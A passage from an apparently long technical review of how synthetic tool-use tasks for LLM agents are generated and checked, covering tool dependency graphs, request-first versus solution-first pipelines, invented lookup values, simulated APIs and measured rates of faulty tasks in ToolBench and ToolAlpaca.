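| Trained model on ToolAlpaca | 84% | 79% |

The graph made the text clearly more varied, but its other gains were smaller. It added 0.21 points of naturalness, whereas the planning step added 0.72. On API-Bank, the graph helped only when the model had to search for a tool before calling it. When the tools were already given, training on randomly drawn tools worked slightly better.

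*ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala et al., 2026) rebuilt ToolFlow from its published prompts and examined about 3,200 dialogues. Only 6.8% of the turns had more than one call, and no call used the output of another call from the same turn. The paper promotes a rival method, and its count ignores values passed to later turns, but the result is still striking because ToolFlow's graph is meant to find tools that work together. ToolWeave invents the tools as well, with parameters such as `technician_id` that connect them from the start, so it doesn't have to guess at links. In its dialogues, 40.7% of turns had calls that used one another's output.

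### What the graphs miss

Many tools belong together only because one person wants them at the same time. Someone planning an evening out may want a restaurant table, a babysitter and a taxi, and none of these bookings needs data from the others. A graph of resource links would not connect them, and a complete temporal graph connects them to everything else too. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tools, uses scenarios from outside the graph to find tools that share a purpose. It builds a graph from 65 tools and 288 links in existing samples, picks two tools that occur in the same scenario, and uses a path between them as the chain. This produced about 1,000 tasks, of which 496 kept the intended dependencies and 249 passed a further review.

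Khandelwal and colleagues write a user goal for each sampled tool sequence, then discard the pairs that a model judges to be poor matches. When they replaced their sampler with a plain random walk, the score of a model trained on the data fell from 19.9% to 12.3% on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests. The sampler also controls the shape of the sequences, so the judge may account for only part of the difference.

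Some real dependencies between tools don't show in their parameters. Xu and colleagues give the example of `delete_all_notes`, which takes no input and returns nothing, so comparing parameters can't link it to any other tool. They have a language model add such missing links and remove false ones. *ToolSpace* (2026) instead derives links from recorded calls. It has three kinds of link: one for data passed from one call to the next, one for a call that changes an object the next call reads or changes, and one for a call that succeeds after another tool has failed. The second kind would link `delete_all_notes` to a call that lists the notes right after it, provided the recordings contain that sequence.

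Poor documentation produces false links. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that matching parameter names may connect a tool that opens a support ticket to one that cancels a cinema ticket, because both have a parameter called `ticket_id`. Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell which values match. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a book service returns both an `author_id` and an `author_legacyId`, while another of its APIs asks for an `authorID` without documenting which of the two it means. Running the calls could settle some of these cases, but Lee and colleagues note that many APIs are no longer available and that a call can succeed even if the value means something else.

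Type matching allows combinations that would work but that hardly anyone would ask for. In one example that Shen and colleagues use to show the strength of back-instruct, the tools turn a piece of music into a picture, merge it with a photo, colour the result, and extract any text from it. The music tool draws things like waveforms, so there is little reason to expect text. The graph allows this sequence because it requires only that each step accept the type of data the previous one returns. The solution also leaves out one of the five sampled tools, so the program that compares tools and links should have rejected it.

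Stricter rules have a drawback too, because they can leave many tools without links. *ParaAgent* (2026) covers 50,011 tools and admits a link only if a panel of language models scores it highly enough. Its 147,503 links divide into 43,087 hard ones, where the second tool requires something from the first, and 104,416 soft ones, where that order is usual but not required. But 16,991 tools, about a third of the catalogue, have no links. A builder who samples only along links would never include these tools in a multi-tool task, even if users often need them alongside other tools.

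## Which comes first, the request or the solution?

A sampled chain of tools contains only their names, so a builder needs to add a request and a reference solution with real arguments to turn it into a task. The builder can produce these in either order. In request-first generation, the generator writes a request and a solver then looks for calls that satisfy it. In solution-first generation, the builder fixes the calls, usually by running them, and the generator then writes a request to fit. TaskBench's back-instruct method falls in between, because GPT-4 starts from a chosen set of tools but writes the request before it fills in the arguments.

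### One task in both orders

Suppose an agent can call two functions. `findConcerts` takes a city and a date, and returns the identifier, style and ticket price of each concert. `buyTickets` takes a concert identifier and a number of tickets. The starting data contain two concerts in Graz on 5 June 2027: a string quartet (C17, €30) and a jazz trio (C22, €24). There are no concerts there on 6 June.

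A request-first generator is given the documentation but not the data, so it can write a request that the data can't satisfy, such as "Buy me two tickets for the jazz concert in Graz on 6 June 2027". The solver searches for that date, gets an empty list, and tries again with "Graz, Austria". It may then give up, which leaves the builder with a request and no solution. It may instead find a jazz trio playing a day earlier and buy two tickets for that. If a model judge accepts the result, the builder records a purchase for the wrong day as the reference solution.

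Suppose the generator happens to write 5 June. A weak solver may still fail, for example by passing "jazz" to `buyTickets` instead of C22. The builder's log again shows a request without a solution, even though this request was solvable.

A solution-first builder begins by running `findConcerts("Graz", "2027-06-05")` and `buyTickets("C22", 2)`. Both calls work, so there is certainly a concert on that date with tickets left. The remaining risk is in the wording. A generator might write any of these requests for the two calls:

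| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Buy me two tickets for the jazz concert in Graz on 5 June 2027. | The task works. |
| Get me tickets for a concert in Graz on 5 June 2027. | The number of tickets is missing, and the quartet would do as well as the jazz trio. |
| Buy two tickets for concert C22. | The solver can skip the search, so the task needs only one tool. |
| Buy two tickets for the Graz concert on 5 June 2027 whose identifier ends in 2. | There is one correct answer, but no user would ask for this. |

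A check that only reruns the two calls would pass all four.

### ToolBench's search for solutions

To build ToolBench, a request-first data set, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write the requests and then look for solutions by calling the real APIs. The usual method for this is ReAct, in which the model reasons briefly, makes one call, reads the result and repeats. This produces a single sequence of calls, so an early mistake can ruin every later step.

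Qin and colleagues instead used a tree in which each branch is a different next step. A depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches an answer or a dead end, then goes back to an earlier point and tries another. According to *RE-GAINS & EnChAnT* (2024), they developed this method because even GPT-4 had a low pass rate on complex requests. The tree search did significantly better than ReAct, so at least some of the requests ReAct had failed on were solvable.

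When the tree search fails too, the same doubt remains. Let s be the share of requests that are solvable, and p the share of those that the solver manages to solve. If every recorded success is genuine, then

pass rate = s × p

*ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass rate of 63.8% for ToolBench's search. The failures could all be solvable requests that the solver missed, all impossible requests, or a mix of the two. For example, if 80% of the requests were solvable and the solver succeeded on 80% of those, the pass rate would be 64%. Some requests could also have failed because an API was down during the search.

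Zhou and colleagues examined ToolBench's test requests because every model they tried had scored poorly, and found that some were impossible to satisfy with the supplied tools. To illustrate how their human raters worked, they also include a request for a list of film genres and "the basic information about a specific cast member". The request never identifies the cast member, and lists the person's name among the things to look up.

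A successful search can also contain mistakes. ToolBench treats the path that led to an answer as correct, but Zhou and colleagues found wrong tool calls in some of these paths. A model trained on such paths learns the mistakes, and a benchmark that used the paths as reference solutions would penalize solvers that avoided the mistakes.

Discarding requests when the search for a solution fails removes the impossible ones, but also possible ones that were too hard for the solver. *GOAT* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a self-reinforcing bias, because the model finds correct calls mainly for requests it already handles well, so the surviving data are mostly easy. In a benchmark, the same filter would remove the tasks that best separate strong agents from the builder's own solver.

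### How ToolGrad builds a chain

ToolGrad adds one API at a time to a growing solution and derives the request from the calls. Zhou and colleagues took ToolBench's catalogue, removed poorly documented APIs, and kept those that an agent could call successfully within ten attempts. Each round then has four steps, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wherever a model is needed:

1. **Propose.** The model receives short descriptions of 50 randomly drawn APIs, together with the calls collected so far. It picks up to three APIs that could extend them and writes an instruction for each.
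2. **Execute.** A separate agent for each proposed API makes real calls, and tries other inputs if the first ones fail. It reports the full history and whether it got a reasonable result.
3. **Select and extend.** The model chooses one API from the successful reports, or none. It also decides whether the new call continues an existing chain or starts another, and a program adds the call there.
4. **Write.** The model writes a request, and a response to it, that fit all the calls collected so far.

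The proposal step saves money because most of the 50 APIs are unrelated to the current calls. The model can reject those from their descriptions, and at most three go on to the expensive execution step.

In symbols, if Wₜ is the set of chains after round t, the update is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ with the call to APIⱼ added to chain Cₖ

where the model chooses both j and k. The name ToolGrad comes from an analogy with the gradients that guide each step of training a neural network. The choice of API plays that role here, and the method computes no actual gradients.

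After ten rounds, the calls and the latest request become one item of data. Zhou and colleagues ran the process 500 times and compared it with ToolBench's search:

| | ToolBench's search | ToolGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 63.8% | 99.8% |
| Tool uses in the recorded solution | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Language model calls during generation | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Tool calls during generation | 34.3 | 20.0 |

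ToolGrad finds longer solutions than ToolBench's search with 42% fewer tool calls. The two methods average almost the same number of model calls, but ToolGrad wastes fewer runs. If the averages include failed runs, ToolBench's search used about 101 model calls for each usable item and ToolGrad used 64.

The pass rates are much less comparable than they appear in the table. ToolBench's search passes if it satisfies an existing request. ToolGrad fails only if none of the proposed APIs returns a usable result in any of the ten rounds, so its 99.8% is the share of runs that produced at least one working call. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a solver could complete the finished requests without seeing the calls they were based on.

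The prompt for the writing step forbids any mention of tools and requires a realistic reason for the request. The request must need every call and include the exact input values from the calls. Like ToolBench's rule about required parameters, this last rule can make an earlier call in a chain unnecessary.

One of the examples in the prompt has this fault. Its three calls search the code-sharing site GitHub for machine learning projects, then fetch the details of a project called TensorFlow, and then list its contributors. The example request already includes the name TensorFlow, so a solver can skip the search. A benchmark that compared tool sequences would mark that solver wrong for leaving out the unnecessary call.

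### GOAT starts from the documentation

ToolGrad builds its chains as it goes, from random batches of APIs. Min and colleagues plan theirs in advance, using only the documentation of the APIs an agent will have. They first link the output of every API to every input of every other API, then remove bad links in three stages. A comparison of the descriptions, which takes little compute, removes the clearly unrelated pairs. A language model then judges whether each remaining output could serve as the input. For the links that survive, the model runs the first API, puts part of its output into a call to the second, and checks that the second call makes sense as a continuation.

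Min and colleagues draw connected sets of up to four APIs from this graph and sort them so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The model runs the calls in that order and describes each one in plain language. It takes an argument from an earlier output where the graph has a link, and otherwise makes up a plausible value based on the documentation. It then condenses the descriptions into one request that states the overall goal, and writes an answer from the outputs.

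They argue that this order is easier because working out which calls will meet a request takes planning, while describing calls that have already run is closer to summarizing, which language models do well. To test this, they trained Llama-2-13B on data generated in each order and measured its success on RestBench, a set of human-written requests for a film database and for Spotify.

| Training data | Film database | Spotify |
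|---|---|---|
| Request first | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Calls first | 7.0% | 28.1% |

The Spotify gain is substantial, but the other gain is two requests in a hundred, and each figure comes from a single training run. The experiment also measures how much a model learns from the data, not whether each task is sound, and a model can learn from a data set that contains many faulty tasks. Min and colleagues had people check the pipeline's output for their own benchmark, GOATBench, which has 660 tasks.

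### DIVE collects evidence before it writes a question

ToolGrad and GOAT both build a specific set of tool calls and then describe it. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent research a subject and then look for a question in what it has found. It uses 373 tools for finance, medicine, biology, academic publishing and general web research. Each task starts with a subject (such as the cancer drug erlotinib), 15 to 50 of the tools, and a few questions from other data sets as examples of the form a question can take.

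Claude Sonnet 4 takes up to six steps with the tools and saves what they return. It then writes a question and a short answer based only on these results. The question becomes the starting point for another round of research, after which the model rewrites it to be harder. With E for the accumulated evidence, Q for the question and A for the answer, round k is

Eₖ = collect(Qₖ₋₁, Eₖ₋₁)

(Qₖ, Aₖ) = derive(Qₖ₋₁, Eₖ)

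The process stops after three rounds. The success check compares only the answers, so a solver can use calls that the generator did not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the tasks are solvable and checkable by construction, because each question combines evidence that real calls returned. Some subset of those calls must therefore lead to the answer.

When they gave 4,000 sampled tasks to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its pass rate fell from 66.8% after one round to 51.1% after two and 41.2% after three. They interpret the drop as growing difficulty, and the average number of tool calls did rise from 4.6 to 10.1. But the formula for ToolBench's pass rate also applies here. Each rewrite adds conditions to the question, and the model can get any of them wrong, so s may have fallen along with p.

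For their training data, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had the same model attempt 114,000 tasks, kept 48,000 solutions with matching answers, and discarded the tasks the model failed. The pipeline therefore ends with the same filter that request-first builders use, and has the same weakness. In an audit of 200 samples, human reviewers agreed with the model judges every time, but the audit tested whether the judges graded answers correctly, not whether the questions were sound.

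### An easy and a hard request for the same calls

Fixing the calls first also makes it easier to test the effect of wording alone. For *TRAJECT-Bench*, a language model assembled 2,000 sets of independent calls from descriptions of common kinds of task, such as finding accommodation. It then wrote a simple and a hard request for each set. The simple request states every need and the important values, while the hard one only implies them, for example by mentioning hotels "with good record" where the simple one would ask for results sorted by review score.

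Claude 4 chose exactly the right tools for 84.6% of the simple requests and 44.5% of the hard ones. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 67.6% and 13.5%. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests agents on only the hard requests and also requires them to search for tools.

Because the calls are identical, the drop must come from the requests. Models may be bad at inferring what a user wants, or the hard requests may no longer contain enough information to identify the tools. A model judge also rated how well the chosen calls would satisfy each request, and Claude 4's average fell from 8.5 to 4.9. If the solvers had mostly found good alternatives to the reference calls, this rating should have fallen less. But a request with missing information would lower both scores.

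### Are solution-first tasks solvable by construction?

Running the calls before writing the request confirms that the APIs responded, the arguments were acceptable, and the tools could produce the result the builder recorded. When the request is written first, none of this has been confirmed yet. But a solver must also be able to work out suitable calls from the request and tools alone, and running the calls in advance is no evidence that it can.

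One example printed for TRAJECT-Bench shows the gap. The reference solution fetches hotel reviews from Priceline, a travel booking site, for the hotel with identifier 700022612. Neither the simple nor the hard request includes that identifier or the name of any hotel. The call returned an error because it found no reviews, and the reference answer reports the error to the user. A model judge and human inspectors are supposed to have removed such cases. The same omission could occur in GOAT, where the model invents some of the arguments, then condenses its descriptions into a general goal and may drop a value that only the user could supply.

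The hard version of the hotel request also allows more than one valid answer. It refers to "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", which fits Hotels.com as well as Priceline, and the benchmark's travel tools include both. A solver that chose Hotels.com would fail the exact match.

Results on GOATBench suggest that this problem extends beyond odd examples. On tasks that combine several services, GPT-4.1's chosen APIs overlapped with the reference set by only 22.7% on average, compared with 59.4% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on GOAT's data. Yet GPT-4.1 satisfied 27.4% of the requests and the Llama model 12.3%. This is likely because GPT-4.1 often found acceptable routes that the builders had not recorded, while the smaller model had learned which APIs the pipeline tends to use. However, GPT-4.1 also judged success and may have been too lenient with its own answers.

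A request can also include information that the solver is supposed to find. In one chain printed in TRAJECT-Bench, the solver looks up an Ed Sheeran song on SoundCloud, gets its track number from the metadata, and uses the number to download the lyrics. The reference answer confirms the track number "as you mentioned". If the user had already supplied the number, the solver could have downloaded the lyrics directly, and the chain of three dependent calls would test very little.

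Other tasks are solvable but pointless. In one TRAJECT-Bench request, the user wants search suggestions for a red office chair and a bikini top. In the hard version, the user is moving house on a tight budget and wants the bikini top "to round out accessories". DIVE's questions are stranger. One is about a plastic-degrading enzyme whose database entry was last modified in the same calendar month that a certain review article came out. Its gene must also have a synonym that matches a related gene's name minus one character. These conditions narrow the search to one answer, which is useful for automatic checking, but a biologist would have no reason to combine them.

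Even a sound task may stop being solvable, because the data behind live tools change. Another DIVE question describes a Stanford researcher with exactly 260 publications that have at least ten citations each. If another of the researcher's papers goes from nine citations to ten, the description becomes false, and the solver may reject the correct person. *Failure Broadens* avoids such changes in TRAJECT-Bench by replaying recorded results, which keeps the agents' answers comparable with the reference answers. The agent must retry until it makes a correct call, so calling another equally suitable service presumably counts as a mistake.

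## How are invented details made to match the tools?

ToolBench prompted ChatGPT to invent exact values, because tools cannot use vague inputs like "an address" or "my friend". Some tools accept any exact value, but others look it up in their own data, and an invented value is useless if it isn't there.

### Free values and lookup values

A free value can be anything the user likes, such as the theme of a party or the company name on a logo. A lookup value has to match something in the tool's data, such as an order number, a web address or an email account. The same words can be either, depending on the tool. "Larkspur Bakery" is a free value for a service that designs logos and a lookup value for one that returns share prices.

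Suppose a florist's system has three functions: `getOrder`, `moveDelivery` and `addCard`. A generator that has seen only their documentation writes this request:

> Move my flower order 58213 to Friday 14 May 2027, and add a card that reads "Good luck in Lisbon, Marta".

| Value | Kind | What the tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Good luck in Lisbon, Marta" | free | any text |
| 14 May 2027 | lookup | a day on which the florist delivers |
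| 58213 | lookup | an order that exists, belongs to this user and is still undelivered |

The florist's table holds orders 58101 to 58140. The invented number has the right format, so it passes a check against the input schema, but all three functions return "order not found". Since nothing else in the request identifies the order, the best an agent can do is tell the user that it can't be found. A success check that tests whether the delivery was moved would fail this agent and an agent that did nothing alike. The wrong number makes the task unusable, even though the tools belong together and the card's wording is fine.

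Lookup values that name public things are less risky. A language model can usually supply names that a travel or film service will recognize, such as Madrid for an airport search or *Casablanca* for a film search, but it has no information about which orders a particular shop has taken.

### What AnyTool's authors removed

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, found both missing and invented values among ToolBench's test requests. AnyTool is an agent that searches ToolBench's whole catalogue for suitable APIs, and they wanted a fair test for it. ToolBench's own scoring counted a request as passed if a model judge decided that the APIs the agent had picked could not satisfy it. An agent that picked APIs at random scored 99.0%. Du and colleagues dropped that rule, which meant that they needed a set of requests that could all be solved, so they reviewed every request by hand. They removed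 four kinds:

- requests that lack essential information, such as a phone number the user never gives or a reference to "my friend"
- requests with fake parameters, such as web addresses that don't exist
- requests that tell the agent which API to use
- unreasonable requests, such as one about popular films on a certain site, which they considered too broad to grade

The counts below combine their six subsets into ToolBench's three groups.

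| Group | Before review | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 600 | 389 | 65% |
| Several tools, same category | 400 | 205 | 51% |
| Several tools, same collection | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| All | 1,100 | 632 | 57% |

Fewer requests passed the filtering rules as the tools became more varied. Invented values could explain this, since a request for several services usually needs more of them. If each value independently had a 90% chance of being valid, a request with one value would be sound 90% of the time, and a request with five only 59%. However, Du and colleagues don't report how many requests each rule removed, and two of the four rules don't concern values.

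Not all the removed requests were impossible, either. AnyTool's pass rates correspond to about 505 solved requests in the full set and 369 in the reduced one. If both figures come from the same runs, GPT-4 judged that the agent had solved about 136 of the 468 removed requests. Some of those presumably named an API or were very broad but could still be solved. In other cases, GPT-4 may have accepted an answer that worked around a missing detail.

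### Taking values from existing records

The safest way to get a valid order number is to look one up before writing the request. Du and colleagues did something similar for their 400-request benchmark, AnyToolBench. They had GPT-4 browse the catalogue, choose APIs, call them, and write a request based on what they returned. The prompt also has slots for an email address, a phone number and a web address, presumably so that the researchers could insert working ones.

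A generator that has seen the answers can easily reveal them in the request, as in ToolGrad's TensorFlow example. In one of AnyToolBench's published requests, the user wants a picture based on the current number one song on the Billboard chart, and then names the song, "Bad Habit" by Steve Lacy.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real values and hides them from the solver. It has 323 tasks that change data in imitations of three Tencent products: the game Honor of Kings, QQ Music and Tencent Meeting. A language model fills one database for each product before anyone writes a task. The three databases have 41 tables and 76,317 rows in total.

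The model fills the tables in a set order because rows refer to one another. A song belongs to an album, and an album belongs to an artist. These references are foreign keys, columns whose values must match the identifier of a row in another table. A program uses the foreign keys to work out which tables depend on which, and the model fills the independent ones first. It creates artists, then albums, then songs, and finally the entries that put songs in playlists. It must pick the song for each entry from those already in the database, and the database rejects any row that refers to something missing. If the model created these entries before the songs, it would have to invent song identifiers that might not match any song created later.

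Foreign keys guarantee that a song's album exists, but not that the rest of the data make sense. Scripts therefore find and repair errors such as events in an impossible order, totals that don't match the rows they summarize, and contradictory status fields.

To write a task, Claude Opus 4.7 receives a temporary copy of the database, which it can search directly with SQL, the standard language for database queries. It can also run code. It then goes through four steps:

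1. It inspects the data for a particular user.
2. It decides which records the task should affect.
3. It makes the changes.
4. It summarizes them as something the user might ask for.

A program compares the database before and after, and saves the difference as the target for the success check. Values from the database could leak into the request in the last step, so a rewriting step replaces each one with the rule that produced it. For example, if the generator finds three songs in a user's favourites that are no longer available and adds them to a playlist, the request refers to the unavailable songs in the user's favourites instead of listing them. Values a user would naturally choose, such as the playlist's name or a range of dates, stay in the request. In the florist example, the order number would become something like "my order of white tulips", as long as the user has only one such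 order.

The solver sees only this request and between 25 and 33 ordinary tools, depending on the product. It has no SQL or access to the generator's copy, so it has to find the songs by going through the favourites. Zheng and colleagues keep a request only if at least two of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1) reproduce the recorded changes using the generator's SQL and code tools. One of the three wrote the task, so agreement from a single outside model may be enough. Because all three have more access than the solver, their agreement is evidence that the request identifies the right records, but not that the solver can reach them with the ordinary tools.

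The benchmark results partly fill that gap. Kimi-K3 completed 87.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, using only the ordinary tools. Few of these successes can be luck, because a task changes 24.9 rows on average and partial completion earns no credit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.6% when allowed to run code, but still not SQL. The details in the completed tasks must have been valid and possible to find. The remaining tasks may be faulty or just hard.

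### Creating records to fit the request

A builder who draws values from existing records can only write requests that those records support. If no user in the database has a late delivery, the builder can't write a task about one. The alternative is to write the request first and then create the data it needs.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, describe a pipeline called SynthAPI that works this way. It was built at Apple to produce training data, and made 458,752 tasks for 64 invented apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each app as working code, including the format of its data, but the app starts without any records. The model then builds a task in this order:

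1. It writes a request, such as "buy a red mug".
2. It writes a program that checks whether the request has been met.
3. It creates the records without which the task would be impossible. Here these are a red mug in the shop's catalogue and the user's account details.
4. It adds batches of distractors, such as similar products and old orders.
5. It writes a second program that carries out the request.

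Let B be the starting data, π the program that carries out the request, and v the check, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Szot and colleagues keep a task only if

v(B) = 0 and v(π(B)) = 1

The first condition requires that the task starts out incomplete, and the second requires that it can be completed. The first can fail if the check is too loose. For example, if one of the distractors is an old order for a red mug, a check that looks for any red mug order would return 1 before the agent had done anything.

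These conditions don't detect tasks that depend on values the agent can't discover. The model has access to the whole database when it writes π, so π can buy the mug by its product number without searching for it. If the shop's search tool can't find products by colour, π still works, but an agent that starts from the words "red mug" may be unable to find the mug. Szot and colleagues later had another model, GLM-5.2, attempt each task up to four times through the agent's own interface, and discarded the tasks it never completed. That would remove most tasks with undiscoverable values, along with some that were only difficult.

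### Keeping several tools consistent

Each SynthAPI task uses a single app, and each E-Bench task a single database. Creating records is harder when a request combines separate services, because the records in one service have to be consistent with those in the others. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel with one address in a booking service and another in a navigation service. Each record is fine by itself, but however capable the agent is, if it books the hotel and then plans a route there, the route will lead to the wrong place.

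A builder can prevent some of these conflicts by generating the services' data in an order that lets later data draw on earlier data. *Gaia2* (2026) fills a simulated phone with invented data, starting with the contacts. Before a model writes an email, the program retrieves the contact list so that the people in the email are on it. It checks the people in calendar events against the same list. The phone also has an app that lists flats to rent and another that gives crime rates by postcode, and the model generates crime rates for the postcodes in the flat listings.

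The paper lists the conflicts that remain. A message may say that someone is free when the calendar shows them in a meeting. Two people may be close friends in their chats but strangers in their emails. A message may also mention a photo that isn't in the phone's files, so a natural-sounding request to forward it would be impossible to carry out.

CrossEnv repairs the data for each task separately. Yu and colleagues start with services whose databases a model has built independently, and choose a goal that needs at least two of the services. The pipeline then picks the records that the task will use, adds any that are missing, and resolves conflicts so that, for example, a hotel has the same address in every database. It plans the data and the reference solution together because they depend on each other. A booking that the agent has to cancel must exist at the start or result from an earlier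 call, but one that the agent has to make must not exist yet, so the pipeline cannot simply add everything the request mentions.

The pipeline next runs the planned calls. If one fails, it revises the data or the plan and tries again. It writes the final wording of the request only after a successful run, so this is solution-first generation with records created for each task. The pipeline keeps a task only if rerunning the calls from the start gives the same results and an agent completes the task in at least two of five attempts.

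In a sample of 100 tasks, every reference solution ran and passed all its checks. This is expected, since any task that failed this test should have been excluded. Yu and colleagues obtained a more useful result on part of the sample, where leaving out a required step always kept the agent from getting full credit. The services are still simpler than real ones, whose data and interfaces change.

### Letting a model play the tools

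Another way to deal with order 58213 is to have a language model simulate the florist's system. Given the call `getOrder(58213)`, the model can invent an order for a bunch of tulips. It can answer a call with any plausible value, so the builder doesn't need a database. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this idea for safety testing. A model imitates the tools while an agent works through generated cases, and the researchers look for risky behaviour. A simulated bank suits this purpose because no one loses money when the agent makes a mistake.

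The drawback is that the answers are invented too, so their quality depends on how well the model imitates the tool. For *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, called MirrorAPI, specifically to imitate tools. They called APIs on RapidAPI, recorded the responses, and added some synthetic examples that GPT-4o had modelled on real ones. This gave them 95,272 training pairs of a call and its response, covering 7,437 APIs.

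They then compared its answers with real ones, using the two measures in the table. BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences between the simulated and the real response, and identical texts score 100. The judge's score, from 1 to 10, is GPT-4o's rating of how well the response fits the documentation and the call.

| Calls tested | BLEU, GPT-4o | BLEU, MirrorAPI | Judge, GPT-4o | Judge, MirrorAPI |
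|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs in the training data, many examples | 10.0 | 74.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| APIs in the training data, some examples | 12.4 | 80.0 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| APIs in the training data, few examples | 14.8 | 86.3 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 35.6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 89.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

MirrorAPI imitates familiar APIs well, but its BLEU score falls by more than half on successful calls to new APIs. This is unsurprising, because a model can learn from documentation that a film service returns a title and a year, but not which films the service has. On these calls, the judge preferred OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 7.7, to MirrorAPI.

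GPT-4o got its lowest judge score on failed calls. It may have given helpful answers to calls that the real API would have refused, and such answers make an invented order number seem to work. Guo and colleagues kept about 10,000 failed calls in their training data so that MirrorAPI would learn to return errors.

They also ran agents on 158 generated requests with the real APIs, with MirrorAPI, and with GPT-4o simulating the APIs. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while those with GPT-4o were much lower. But before the comparison, the team had removed requests that seemed unsolvable or whose APIs had failed. Requests with invented lookup values were probably among those removed, and a simulator and a real service would differ most on such requests. One of the two scores also came from a judge that saw only the request and the final answer, so it could tell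 whether an answer was complete but not whether a hotel price in it was made up.

### Errors in simulated answers

MirrorAPI's response depends only on the call and the documentation:

response = M(call, documentation)

where M is the trained model. There is no term for earlier calls, so nothing prevents contradictions between them. A search may return a hotel at €90 a night, and a request for its details may then return €140. In a multi-tool task, where one call uses the result of another, this can make a correct chain of calls look wrong.

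*SynthTools* (2025) gives the simulating model a description of the task's current state along with each call. If the description lists order 58213 as a bunch of tulips due on Wednesday, every answer about the order can match it. The builder still creates a record, but as text for the model to read instead of a row in a database.

Models are bad at keeping a description of the data up to date, even when it starts out complete. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full data before a call, the call, and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data, and a program compared their predictions with a real run. When the call changed nothing, the models left the data correct at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they predicted the new data exactly in only 10% to 23% of cases. The range was 36% to 72% for a single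 change, and no model got above 4% for five changes.

A few of these errors are harmless or unavoidable, such as a timestamp that depends on when the tool runs. The models also had their reasoning mode turned off, and newer ones may do better. More worryingly, on calls that made at least three changes, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the changes wrong. In the florist example, such a model would reply that it had added the card but leave the order's price unchanged. The agent would have no sign of a problem until a later call returned the wrong total, and a state check would count the error as the agent's.

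Simulated failures can be misleading as well. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares imitations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with recordings of the real tools. An imitation based only on the documentation returned generic error messages, while one based on the tools' observed behaviour returned the specific codes and formats that Lark uses. Agents often use error messages to correct their next call, so vague messages can make a task harder than it would be with the real tools.

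The damage to a final score may still be modest. *Gecko* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether agents had completed tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, based on runs with real tools and runs with simulated ones. The judge recognized 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognized 87.5% of the failures in both cases. But those tasks came with sound starting data, so the result doesn't cover requests with invented lookup values.

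*Firefly* (2026) limits how much its simulator can make up. The simulator stores real responses from an earlier exploration of the tools. If the agent's call means the same as one made then, the simulator returns the stored response unchanged. If the call differs in a small detail, such as the file format, a model adapts the stored response. Any other call gets an error. As a result, 78.9% of the responses that reached agents were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. But a call with an invented order number would match no earlier call and would get an error, as it would from the real florist. A simulator can make a request with an invented lookup value work only by behaving differently from the real tool, so as simulators become more accurate, the values in requests increasingly have to come from real or purpose-made records.

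## How many generated tasks are faulty?

The most complete counts of faulty tasks cover two data sets from 2023, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. ChatGPT wrote the requests in both, and a newer generator may make fewer mistakes. The counts still matter because researchers were testing agents on ToolBench's requests in 2026.

### Six kinds of fault

In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) set out six criteria for data of this kind, three for the request and three for the calls recorded as its solution. They then used ChatGPT to check about 125,000 request-solution pairs from ToolBench's training set and 4,200 from ToolAlpaca's. The percentages are the shares ChatGPT flagged.

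| Criterion | Example of a fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: the request contains every detail needed | The user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence: the parts of the request belong together | The user wants details of all NBA players and a random Chuck Norris joke | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability: the APIs can do what the user asks | The user wants to create an email address, but the APIs only list domains and fetch messages | 18.2% | 12.7% |
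| Parameter alignment: the arguments match the request | The user never names a place, but the call looks up San Francisco | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency: the calls do everything the user asks | The user wants a video made from pictures, but the call fetches trending videos | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality: there are no needless calls | The user wants basketball news, and a second call fetches trading news | 45.1% | 15.9% |
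| **Any fault in the request** | | 47.3% | 27.2% |
| **Any fault in the request or the calls** | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The examples for sufficiency and minimality come from the prompt that ChatGPT received, and the others from the authors' lists of faulty data.

A pair counts as faulty if it has even one unnecessary call, and an incoherent request can still be solvable, so the 84.0% figure doesn't mean that 84% of the tasks are impossible. Wrong calls don't affect ToolBench's own test because its requests come without recorded calls.

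Iskander and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap between the data sets. First, ToolBench uses real APIs, whose documentation is often unclear, while ToolAlpaca's documentation is cleaner because ChatGPT rewrote it. Second, ToolBench requests can need up to five calls, while ToolAlpaca requests need at most two.

### How reliable are the counts?

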